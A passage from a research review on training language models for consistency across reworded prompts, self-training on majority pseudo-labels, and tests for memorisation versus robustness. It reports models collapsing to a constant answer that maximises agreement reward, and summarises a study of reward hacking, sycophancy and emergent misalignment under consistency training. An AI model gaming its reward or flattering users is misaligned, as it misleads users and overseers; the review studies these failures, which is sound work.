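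The gains in consistency may come from the prompt rather than the training. Choi tested the trained models with a prompt that told them to restate the question first, but gave the original models an ordinary prompt. A fair comparison would give the original models the same instructions.

The choice of questions also favours Llama. Choi kept only questions that the original Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly under all eight orders of the options for one or two of the three wordings. Llama's starting score comes from questions chosen because it was inconsistent on them, so even a random change to the model would probably have made it look more consistent. This may be why Llama improved much more than Mistral and Qwen on general knowledge.

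### New phrasings from other writers

Yan and colleagues provide better evidence that stability can transfer to phrasings from another source. They used their method, CoIN, to train Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on 25 data sets with human-written templates. They then tested it on instructions from PromptBench, a separate collection, altered with typos, substituted words, random strings of characters and paraphrases. The training data included none of these instructions, and paraphrasing was the only one of the four alterations used in training. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, CoIN raised accuracy by 2.5 percent on average, and the results varied less between instructions.

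All the test tasks had appeared in training, so the result concerns new phrasings of familiar tasks. Sadrieh tested CoIN on new tasks and found less benefit. In three of the four models, answer variance was higher with CoIN than with plain mixing. The new tasks can't fully explain the difference, because the same three models also had higher variance with CoIN on tasks and templates used in training.

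Sun and colleagues tested five models that had been trained on large collections of instructions. On two benchmarks, MMLU and part of BIG-bench, they compared instructions from those collections with new ones written by students. Overall accuracy was lower with the new instructions in all five models, by 2.2 to 5.6 points. The drops in the paper's results average 3.8 points, although its text reports more than five. The largest Flan-T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, lost only 2.2 points, but the standard deviation of its accuracy across instructions rose from 2.1 to 5.2 points. Across Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between familiar and new instructions didn't shrink with size.

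In another experiment, the largest Flan-T5 model received an instruction from its training data that belonged to a different task. On average over seven data sets, it did better with this wrong but familiar instruction than with correct new ones. The wrong instruction asked for the same form of answer as the real task, so it may have helped mainly by showing the model how to reply. Still, a model that relied only on the meaning of its instructions should have done worse with the wrong one.

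Performance fell less when the new instructions resembled those used in training. On MMLU, where the students wrote general instructions for multiple-choice questions, four of the five models lost less than one point or gained slightly. In the largest Flan-T5 model, the hidden states for the MMLU instructions were also closer to those for trained instructions than the hidden states for the BIG-bench instructions were. A small drop on held-out templates can therefore mean that the model has learned the task, or only that the new templates are similar to the trained ones. Distinguishing between these explanations requires tests designed to detect memorised surface forms.

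## What happens when the model's own answers serve as training labels?

Training a model on its own majority answers often makes it more accurate, because the majority answer tends to be right more often than a single answer. But the training rewards agreement whether or not the answer is right, so it can also turn unstable errors into stable ones. If training continues too long, the model may give the same answer to every question.

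### One round of the loop

A developer starts with unlabelled questions and a few templates. A program inserts each question into every template, and the model answers all the versions. The most common answer to a question becomes its pseudo-label, and the developer trains the model to give that answer under every template. The trained model can then label the questions for another round of training.

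Let $x_{ij}$ be version $j$ of question $i$, with $j=0,\dots,k$, and let $m_i$ be the majority answer. With the usual cross-entropy loss, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N(k+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=0}^{k} \ln \pi(m_i \mid x_{ij})$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability. The correct answer $c_i$ doesn't appear in the formula.

In the earlier table of ten questions, the majority answer is right on questions 1 to 4, 6 and 7. If the training works perfectly, it will remove the flips on questions 6 and 7 by making the model answer correctly in every wording. Questions 5 and 8 will become stable errors because their majority answers were wrong, even though the model answered each correctly in one wording. Question 9, where the model had switched between two wrong answers, will also become a stable error.

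| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the original wording | 60% | 60% |
| Questions with more than one answer | 50% | 0% |
| Right in every wording | 40% | 60% |
| Right in at least one wording | 80% | 60% |
| Stable errors | 1 | 4 |
| AUROC of the suspicion score | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Without an answer key, the developer can see only that the flips have disappeared.

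Repeating the loop strengthens whichever answer the model already gives most often. Suppose a question has two possible answers and five wordings, and the model's answers to the wordings are independent. If the model has a 60 percent chance of being right on each wording, the majority answer is right 68 percent of the time, but if the chance is 40 percent, that falls to 32 percent. Accuracy therefore rises if the model favors the right answer on more than half of the questions where its answers vary.

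### The 1,000 questions after training

In the earlier example, the model answered 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and rewording changed 10 percent of the right answers and 50 percent of the wrong ones. Suppose self-training reduces the share of wrong answers that change to 10 percent, while accuracy stays at 80 percent and right answers change as often as before.

| Original answer | Flips | Stays the same | Total |
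|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Wrong | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| **Total** | **100** | **900** | **1,000** |

The drop in total flips from 180 to 100 could be mistaken for an improvement, but flips no longer help identify errors. Among both the answers that flip and the stable ones, 20 percent are now wrong. A flip therefore multiplies the odds of an error by $0.1/0.1 = 1$, and the AUROC has fallen from 0.70 to 0.50. A reviewer who checks the 100 unstable answers will find 20 errors, no more than in 100 answers picked at random. The number of errors among the stable answers has risen from 100 to 180.

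Training might also make right answers more stable. If only 2 percent of them flip, the unstable answers are 16 right ones and 20 wrong ones. A flip is then as strong a sign of error as before training, but only 20 of the 200 wrong answers flip, down from 100, and the AUROC is 0.54.

Even training that improves the model can have this effect. Suppose it corrects 60 of the 100 unstable errors, makes the other 40 stable and loses no right answers. Accuracy rises to 86 percent, but all 140 remaining errors are stable, so rewording the prompt can no longer reveal them.

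### Training templates to agree

Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, made an early case for training without labels. They gave T0, a model trained on many prompt templates, tasks that its training had not included. Their method picks two templates for an unlabelled example, takes the model's answer under one as the pseudo-label and trains the model to give that answer under the other. It compares pairs of templates instead of taking a majority vote, but it also trains the model towards a common answer across all the templates.

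The easiest way to agree is to give every example the same label. Zhou and colleagues tried to prevent this by training only a small set of added parameters with LoRA and by stopping before the answers collapsed. To decide when to stop, they used Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement between templates, $\bar P$, with the agreement expected by chance, $\bar P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

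If "yes" and "no" are equally common, chance agreement is 0.5, so an observed agreement of 0.8 gives a kappa of 0.6. If 95 percent of all answers are "yes", chance agreement is 0.905. An observed agreement of 0.91 then gives a kappa of only 0.05, even though the templates agree more often than in the first case.

The method raised accuracy on nine of 11 data sets. The table shows six of them for the three-billion-parameter version of T0. To measure accuracy, Zhou and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities over all templates. The third column is a control in which the model trained on its own answers under the same template, without comparing templates.

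| Data set | Before training | Labels from the same template | Labels from other templates | Kappa, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 64.6% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 0.64 → 0.66 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 78.0% | 82.3% | 82.7% | 0.59 → 0.70 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 27.8% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 0.16 → 0.40 |
| ANLI R1 (harder inference) | 34.6% | 36.1% | 38.4% | 0.22 → 0.15 |
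| Winogrande (sentence puzzles) | 50.9% | 51.1% | 52.0% | 0.40 → 0.51 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 69.2% | 69.2% | 58.3% | 0.26 → 0.46 |

The control shows that agreement between templates accounts for nearly all of the gain on RTE, but on COPA and HellaSwag most of the gain came from training the model on its own answers under the same template. With the 11-billion-parameter version of T0, accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 34.4 to 45.0 percent. The method needed little data, and on two data sets ten unlabelled examples were enough for a clear gain.

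On WSC, however, accuracy fell by 11 points while agreement rose sharply. Zhou and colleagues had used kappa to choose the stopping point, and it was a bad one. When they used an answer key instead, the trained model did better than the original on WSC too. On Winogrande, agreement also rose, but accuracy stayed close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### Labels from reworded questions

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses reworded mathematics problems to produce pseudo-labels for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Another model, Qwen3-32B, first rewords each problem. The model in training then writes eight solutions to each version. The majority answer to each version serves as the label for the other, so a wrong answer that appears under only one wording earns no reward.

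The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH, a set of competition problems. MATH500 is a test set of similar problems, and AMC consists of problems from an American mathematics competition.

| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% |
| Verified answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% |
| Majority answers, original problems | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% |
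| Majority answers, original and reworded problems | 80.2% | 93.5% | 49.7% |
| Labels exchanged between wordings | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% |

On MATH500, exchanging labels did almost as well as training on verified answers, and on GSM8K it did better. Part of the large gain on GSM8K probably comes from learning to present answers properly, since a model that solves 72 percent of MATH500 should be able to solve more than 28 percent of these much easier problems.

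The fourth row is the fairest comparison because it uses the same original and reworded problems without exchanging their labels. Exchanging the labels added between 0.2 and 1.5 points to that row's scores on these three tests. For Llama 3.2 3B, the exchange raised scores by about two points on MATH500 and AMC but lowered the GSM8K score by one. Most of the improvement over the untrained model therefore doesn't depend on the exchange.

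### Rewarding similar answers

Long answers rarely match word for word, so a majority vote can't produce a pseudo-label for them. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland instead reward an answer for resembling the answers to other wordings of the same question. Their method, Con-RAG, applies to systems that look up documents before answering, where rewording a question can also change the answer by changing which documents are retrieved.

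For each of $n$ rewordings, the model writes $g$ answers. Answer $o_{ij}$ receives its average similarity to the answers for all the other rewordings:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u \neq i}\sum_{m=1}^{g} \mathrm{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

The researchers used six rewordings with four answers each, and measured how similar the answers were with BLEU, a score based on shared words and phrases. To save time, they compared each answer with only three others.

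The largest gains came from a reward that also compared the model's answers with the correct ones, so they aren't evidence for training without labels. With that reward, Llama 3.1 8B's share of exactly right answers on the trivia set TriviaQA rose from 56 to 77 percent. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B, rewarding only similarity gave 51.5 percent right, rewarding only correct answers gave 54.0, and combining them gave 60.0. The model rewarded only for similarity was more consistent but less accurate than the one rewarded only for correct answers.

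Con-RAG used no reference answers for two sets of questions with long answers. A language model judged both accuracy and whether the answers to different wordings of the same question contained the same information.

| Questions | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ELI5 (requests for simple explanations) | 74% → 78% | 62.8% → 72.7% |
| Natural Questions | 61% → 59% | 53.2% → 59.3% |

Consistency increased on both sets, while accuracy rose slightly on one and fell slightly on the other. A model could also get a high similarity reward by giving vague answers that fit almost any question. To discourage this, the researchers added a KL divergence penalty, which keeps the model's probabilities close to those it had before training.

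### Votes from the past

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, use a model's own votes to train judges, which compare two responses and decide which is better. The votes come from resampling instead of rewording. At each round, the judge evaluates the same pair eight times, with a vote of −1 for the first response and +1 for the second. The method adds the average of these votes, $s_{\text{now}}$, to the average of the labels from earlier rounds, $s_{\text{past}}$:

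$$\hat y = \mathrm{sgn}(s_{\text{now}} + s_{\text{past}})$$

If the current votes average −0.2 and the earlier labels average 0.5, the sum is 0.3 and the second response remains preferred. If the sum is zero, the pair earns no reward. A smaller reward goes to judgements whose written reasons resemble the other reasons.

Qwen3-8B's average score on five tests rose from 70.9 to 73.5. Reinforcement learning with human labels reached 72.5, and an ordinary majority vote reached 71.7. One of the tests counts a judgement as right only if the judge chooses the better response whichever order the two responses appear in, and the score on it rose from 54.3 to 56.9.

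Past labels prevent a temporary change in the model from immediately changing its training target, but they also preserve mistakes. If every earlier label favoured the wrong response, their average is at least as strong as a unanimous vote, so even if all eight current votes favour the right response, they can at most cancel that average for that round.

### The argument for consistency training

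Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should make consistency a general aim of training. Ordinary training judges each response separately, so it can miss failures that appear only when someone compares responses. For example, a model that agrees with whatever view the user expresses may sound reasonable in each conversation, even if it gives contradictory answers when two users with opposite views ask the same question.

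Their proposal adds a consistency term to an ordinary training objective $J$:

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

For two wordings of a question, $\phi$ is 0 if the answers agree and −1 if they don't. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to agreement. Pres and colleagues argue that checking whether two responses agree is easier than specifying the right response, so a language model can do the checking at scale.

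They recognise that a model could satisfy the consistency term with useless answers, such as replies so cautious that they never contradict each other. They therefore recommend combining the term with ordinary training or keeping the model close to its earlier version. As with the consistency penalties described earlier, only the other part of the objective can favour true answers. If that part also relies on the model's own judgement, it may contain the same errors. Their paper argues for a research programme and doesn't test how well the combined objective works.

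### When agreement rises and accuracy collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on its own answers long enough to see the training fail. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B unlabelled mathematics problems and drew 32 solutions to each by resampling. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the majority answer and 0 if it didn't. The model produced new pseudo-labels at every step, so the labels changed as the model did.

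At first, this worked almost as well as training on correct answers. Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems that weren't in the training data roughly doubled at its peak. When the training problems came from a difficult set called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell. At 16 problems per step, the model had trained on only about 6,400 to 9,600 of the set's 17,398 problems when accuracy peaked.

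The reward rose suddenly as accuracy collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the final answer "1". Its probabilities had also moved far from the original model's. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

The reward makes this outcome possible from the start. With many samples, the average reward for a problem is roughly the share of solutions that give the most common answer. If the model solves a problem correctly 60 percent of the time and its errors are spread over many answers, the average reward is about 0.6. If it gives the same wrong answer 90 percent of the time, the average reward is about 0.9. A model that always answers "1" gets the maximum reward on every problem without needing to solve any.

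Zhang and colleagues observed a similar collapse when they trained models on majority answers. One problem asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator of

$$3+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac{1}{3}}}$$

in lowest terms. The model correctly worked out that the fraction is 109/33 and that the sum is 142. It then gave "0" as its final answer. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels improved briefly during this training before falling to almost zero. Here the model could still do the mathematics, but it had learned to ignore the result when reporting an answer.

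Taking labels from reworded problems delayed the collapse in some cases but didn't rule it out. Training with exchanged labels remained stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH problems may allow more varied rewordings. But a model can still give consistent answers to varied rewordings without solving the problems, for example by always answering "0".

### What delayed the collapse

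The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on different test sets, and that correct answers to 1 percent of the DAPO problems were enough to find a good stopping point. Early stopping therefore requires some verified answers, but far fewer than ordinary training.

They also tried labelling all the problems once with the original model and keeping those labels fixed. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was similar to the best results with changing labels. Because the fixed labels differ between problems, the model can no longer get the maximum reward by giving every problem the same answer. But a wrong label stays wrong throughout training.

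Zhang and colleagues tested a compromise in which a second copy of the model, the teacher, produces the labels. After each step, the teacher's parameters move slightly towards those of the model in training:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{model}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. This version stayed stable on both MATH and DAPO, even though it used only the original wordings. After training on DAPO, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 80.6 percent on MATH500 with the slow teacher, 78.0 percent with a teacher that never changed, and 86.6 percent with correct answers as labels. Separating the labels from the current model therefore seems to have prevented collapse more reliably than rewording the problems.

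Training on easier problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues used the third of the DAPO problems on which the original model's solutions agreed most, a selection that requires no answer key. Accuracy didn't collapse during three passes over these problems and reached a level comparable to that from training on all of DAPO with correct answers. The average reward quickly rose to about 0.9, so the model could gain little more reward by no longer solving the problems. Shafayat and colleagues think a collapse could still occur with longer training.

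Choosing problems by agreement removes many unstable errors but keeps self-consistent ones. The accuracy gains suggest that most selected answers were good enough to learn from, but training repeatedly reinforces the wrong answers that remain.

### Why some bad behaviour gets stronger

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied how consistency training affects models that already behave in unwanted ways. They created 108 such models by training open models on examples of unwanted behaviour, then tested seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs. One method has the model answer three times: in plain text, with step-by-step reasoning and in JSON, a structured data format. It keeps an example only if the plain answer agrees with at least one of the others. Other methods choose the most probable answer, ask the model to revise its own answer or train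 it to ignore misleading cues in the prompt.

The results varied by behaviour. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, decreased in 63 percent of runs. Emergent misalignment, a broad tendency towards harmful responses after training on a narrow set of bad examples, decreased in 72 percent. Sycophancy decreased in only 25 percent and usually became worse. A sycophantic model in these tests would agree with a user who said that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 was 8, when it is 6. Reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews decreased in half the runs.

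Africa and Mani derived a condition for when choosing among answers makes a behaviour more common. Suppose a method draws $k$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Let

$$\eta(s) = P(\text{bad answer} \mid \text{score} = s)$$

If $\eta$ rises with the score, keeping the highest-scoring answer makes bad answers at least as common as before, and a larger $k$ can strengthen the effect. The selection makes bad answers less common if $\eta$ falls with the score, and doesn't change how common they are if $\eta$ is flat.

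Suppose that 30 percent of answers are bad and a method keeps the best of three. If bad answers always score higher than good ones, the method keeps a bad answer whenever it draws at least one:

$$1 - 0.7^3 = 0.657$$

If bad answers always score lower, it keeps one only when all three are bad, which happens 2.7 percent of the time.

The same reasoning suggests when training on answers chosen by agreement will add factual errors. Agreement usually goes with correctness, so choosing this way should remove more errors than it adds. But in the earlier semantic entropy results, two models' wrong answers on TruthfulQA tended to look more certain than their right ones. On such questions, choosing by agreement could strengthen the model's misconceptions. This is an analogy and doesn't follow directly from the proof, because agreement depends on the other samples, while the score in the proof depends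 only on the answer itself.

### Most of the effect came without selection

Africa and Mani measured $\eta$ and found it nearly flat in most cases. Choosing among more answers also didn't consistently increase the effect. In tests of reward hacking with Llama 3.1 8B, drawing a single answer worked about as well as or better than choosing among several. The condition is mathematically sound, but it doesn't explain most of the observed changes.

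They therefore tested the simplest form of self-training, in which the model gives one greedy answer to each prompt and trains on all of them. Reward hacking decreased in 70 percent of these runs, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Emergent misalignment decreased in 80 percent, but by an average of only 0.8 points. Training on self-generated answers thus explains much of the improvement that one might otherwise credit to consistency, though the effect on emergent misalignment was smaller than the share of successful runs suggests.

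Sycophancy hardly changed under this simple training, falling by 0.7 points on average. It rose by 4.2 points when the method selected the most probable answer and by 7.8 points when the model revised its answers. This suggests that selection and revision caused much of the increase, although the difference from simple training was statistically significant for only one method.

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy gets stronger because it produces similar answers in different situations, while reward hacking takes many different forms. As evidence, they found that a small and a large Llama model's answers to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This contrast resembles the one between unstable and stable errors, since training for agreement has more to correct when the bad answers disagree with one another.

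The results may not apply directly to ordinary chat models. In Llama models without instruction tuning, consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points, but it had almost no effect in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani also deliberately made their models sycophantic before consistency training. In earlier studies, training models to give the same answers to biased prompts as to neutral ones reduced sycophancy because their answers to neutral prompts, which served as the labels, were usually good.

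### Does a flip still signal an error afterwards?

The studies above report accuracy and agreement, but not how well rewording separates right answers from wrong ones before and after self-training. The loss of the warning signal is therefore an inference from their results. The arithmetic shows how the loss can happen, and the drop in accuracy on WSC shows that agreement can rise while errors increase, but the size of the loss in practice is uncertain.

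The closest evidence concerns resampling rather than rewording. Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model directly on the 30 unlabelled problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Accuracy didn't collapse, probably because the model soon settled on an answer to each problem and then had nothing more to learn from the reward. By the end, it gave the same answer every time it was sampled on nearly every problem. Its remaining errors were therefore probably almost all repeated across samples, so disagreement between samples could no longer identify them. Rewording the problems might still have exposed some of them.

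Self-training on a fixed set of templates may also hide errors only under those templates. Stability often transfers poorly to new templates, so some of the hidden wrong answers could change again under a new one. Right answers might change too, so a change wouldn't necessarily be a good sign of an error.

A developer can check the signal with a modest number of verified answers. If 200 questions have an answer key and the model is 80 percent accurate, about 40 of its answers are wrong. In the earlier example, about 20 of those would flip before training and only 4 afterwards, while the number of right answers that flip would stay at about 16. Counting flips separately for right and wrong answers would show this difference, which the total alone would not.

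It also helps to keep a record of the flips from before the training. In the example where accuracy stays at 80 percent, the original model flipped on 100 of the 200 questions it got wrong. If the trained model still gets the same questions wrong, the old list of flips identifies half of its errors and still has an AUROC of 0.70, while the new list does no better than chance.

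## How can real robustness be told from memorised surface forms?

A robust model keeps its answer when rewording preserves a question's meaning, and changes it when an edit changes the meaning. A model that has memorised surface forms may keep its old answer after an edit changes the correct one, or may lose a right answer when the phrasing is unfamiliar. Counting how often rewording changes the answer can't distinguish the two, because a model that never changes its answer, even when it should, has a count of zero.

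It can be hard to tell whether a model worked out a right answer or remembered it. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked reasoning models for an answer before they had written any reasoning. On school mathematics problems in English and several other widely used languages, a 32-billion-parameter model was right about 20 percent of the time. It could have remembered those answers, since the problems come from GSM8K, which has long been public. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised some of the material but also reasoned internally. On competition problems, early right answers nearly disappeared.

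### One problem in four versions

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, give a template for a cooking problem with slots for a name, a food and four numbers. In one possible version, Sophia can peel 10 onions a minute and sauté 40 in 8 minutes, and the question is how long she needs to peel and sauté 120. Peeling takes 12 minutes and sautéing three batches takes 24, so the answer is 36 minutes.

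The table compares a robust model with two that rely on memorisation. One has memorised 36 as the answer to any problem that looks like this one. The other has memorised the calculation but applies it only when a problem uses the template's wording.

| Version | Correct | Robust model | Stored answer | Stored calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Reworded | 36 | 36 | 36 | unreliable |
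| Sophia peels 6 onions a minute | 44 | 44 | 36 | 44 |
| The onions are already peeled | 24 | 24 | 36 | 36 |

The new number exposes the model that stored the answer, which the rewording can't do. The model that stored the calculation still passes, because the rest of the template is unchanged. Exposing that model takes an unfamiliar phrasing or a changed condition.

Both kinds of change fit into one measure:

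$$D = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{same meaning}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{new correct answer})$$

A robust model has a $D$ of 1. The model with the stored answer has a $D$ of 0, because it gives the same answer in both cases. A model that guesses at random among four options also has a $D$ of 0, because it repeats its answer a quarter of the time whatever the tester changes.

Some of these tests work without an answer key. Twice as many onions must take twice as long, so a tester can check the ratio of two answers without knowing the correct value of either. This check resembles the directional tests in CheckList but is stricter. A model can still pass it with wrong answers. For example, if it misreads "40 onions in 8 minutes" as 8 onions a minute, it answers 15 minutes for 120 onions and 30 minutes for 240. It may make this error in every wording without having memorised anything.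 Answer-changing tests can therefore show whether a model uses the content of a question, but verified answers are needed to check that it uses it correctly.

### New numbers in old problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues made this kind of test well known with GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. Accuracy across the 25 models they tested was lower on the variants than on the originals, which they took as a sign of limited logical reasoning.

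Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that gives each problem its own difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change. With 20 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

The variants also contained larger numbers than the original problems. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be due to harder arithmetic rather than memorisation. They also rewrote the solved examples in the prompt in four ways, and in five of the eight models the effect disappeared under all four. Only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, had results that pointed mainly to patterns learned in training.

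This weakens the original conclusion without refuting it. There are only 100 original problems, so a real drop of a few points could easily miss the threshold. All the retested models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent.

Random variants may also make a model look more robust than it is. Mondorf and colleagues searched for difficult variants by changing one slot at a time and keeping the versions on which the model's response differed most from its usual correct solutions. These variants reduced accuracy by up to five times as much as random ones did. The search selects for failure, so these are worst cases and don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

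One way to measure how far a response strays from correct ones is to average its hidden states and compare the result with those of 200 correct responses to other variants of the same template. For Llama 3.1 8B, this distance separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.80 on three sets of problems. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the response is under the model, was slightly worse than chance at 0.44 to 0.48. Computing the distance requires many verified answers to near-identical problems, which a template can supply automatically, but most real questions don't come from a template.

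### Invented names in familiar articles

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from short problems to whole documents. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten fictitious versions of each introduction by replacing its people, places, dates and numbers. Rules keep each version coherent. For example, if an article reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up.

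All nine models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did significantly worse on the fictitious versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 points. But when a model got a fictitious question wrong, it rarely gave the answer that was right for the real article. A model that had simply memorised its answers would have done so often.

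On questions that only require finding a statement in the text, the accuracy of OLMo 3 7B (in two versions) and GPT-OSS 20B fell by 6.0 to 9.3 points when the answer had changed, but by only 0.3 to 2.2 points when it had stayed the same. The whole document was fictitious in both cases, so if unfamiliar names merely made the text harder to read, accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts in both groups. Perhaps a model finds an answer in a text more easily when it has already partly memorised it. However, the two groups contain different questions, so differences in difficulty could also explain the gap.

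Familiarity still helps recent models, then, but they mostly don't recite stored answers. This makes their errors harder to detect, because changing one number in a question would easily expose a model that recited its answer, but not one that processes the new text slightly less well.

### Do paraphrases reveal memorised benchmarks?

If a test's questions were in a model's training data, the model may rely on their memorised wording and do worse when they are paraphrased. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested for this effect in two models with about seven billion parameters. Each model answered about 300 questions from each of two school science sets, first as published and then as reworded by the other model, with the answer options unchanged.

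| Model | Question set | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% |

Accuracy fell in every case, which fits memorisation, but faulty paraphrases could have the same effect. Navarro Carranza found some that added or dropped information, and the automatic checks looked only at length and at whether the text had changed. Suppose 10 percent of the paraphrases were so bad that the model could only guess among four options. Qwen's accuracy on ARC-Easy would then fall from 90 percent to

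$$0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.835$$

which is about the observed result. The true rate of faults may be much lower, but the paper gives no figure. It also doesn't check whether the questions were in the models' training data. Strict rules for the reply format may have caused some errors too.

Whatever its cause, such a gap makes flips a less reliable warning of error, as with the badly placed instructions described earlier. On ARC-Easy, Mistral's answers went from right to wrong on at least 10 percent of the questions, while only 16 percent were wrong to begin with.

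A stronger test compares texts that a model has seen with similar texts that it can't have seen. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) did this with sentences from medical abstracts. Some came from The Pile, a public collection of text on which six of the seven models tested had trained, and the rest came from abstracts published too late for any of the models to have trained on them. The models had to decide whether each sentence described a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. For the models trained on The Pile, accuracy on seen and unseen sentences differed by less than 1.5 points. Their answers were no more consistent across paraphrases of seen sentences than across paraphrases of unseen ones. When they had to choose between an original sentence and paraphrases of it, they picked the original 24.8 percent of the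 time, which is close to chance.

This is weak evidence against memorisation because the models could hardly do the task. Their accuracy ranged from 17.5 to 32.8 percent, where guessing would give about 25 percent, and a model that guesses has no correct answers that memorisation could preserve. Earlier work cited by Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues suggests that reliable memorisation takes a hundred or more repetitions, and most of these sentences probably appeared far less often. The result does show that a text's presence in the training data is a poor guide to whether a model has memorised it.

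In the same study, 60 to 75 percent of the questions, depending on the model, produced an apparently stable error, meaning that most paraphrases received the same wrong answer. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues suspect that the sentences in these questions are ambiguous. But a model with a slight preference for one of the four categories would produce the same pattern, since greedy decoding turns that preference into a constant answer.

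### Reworded questions fail first

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, avoided these uncertainties by inventing the facts. Each one linked a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. No model could have met these facts before, and guessing gives an error rate of 90 percent. They expected recall to get worse as the number of facts grew, for a reason that comes from information theory. Storing one of $K$ equally likely answers without error takes $\log_2 K$ bits, or 3.32 bits for ten digits. If $M$ facts share a memory of $B$ bits and each gets less than that, the lowest possible error rate $\delta$ satisfies

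$$\log_2 K - h(\delta) - \delta \log_2(K-1) = \frac{B}{M}$$

with $h(\delta) = -\delta\log_2\delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta)$. A memory of 160 bits could hold 50 facts with an error rate of about 1 percent, but with 500 facts at least 65 percent of the answers would be wrong.

The experiment tested wording, although the formula doesn't include it. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with LoRA, presenting each fact in two templates. They then asked the model for the digits directly, in a paraphrase, and in a question that expressed the relation differently.

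| Facts | Direct question: errors | Paraphrase: errors | Relation rephrased: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.5% | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| 2,048 | 5.2% | 19.6% | 23.8% |
| 8,192 | 33.4% | 57.1% | 62.6% |
| 28,672 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

At least 12 percent of the answers that were right under the direct question must have become wrong under the paraphrase with 512 facts, and at least 36 percent with 8,192 facts. A model can thus store a fact well enough to answer one form of a question but not another. Checking for changed answers would flag these right answers as possible errors. Whether the check would still help to find errors depends on how often the wrong answers changed, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

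The gap between direct and paraphrased questions grew from 12 to 24 points, then shrank to 3 because by then the model got nearly everything wrong. A small gap alone is therefore not evidence of robustness.

As expected, more capacity reduced errors. With 8,192 facts, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model got 70 percent of direct questions wrong when LoRA added few parameters and 10.5 percent wrong when it added 16 times as many. But random digits are an extreme case, because real facts are connected to one another. When Wang and colleagues let ten questions depend on each stored fact, the model could answer many more questions before it failed.

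### Stable accuracy can hide memorisation

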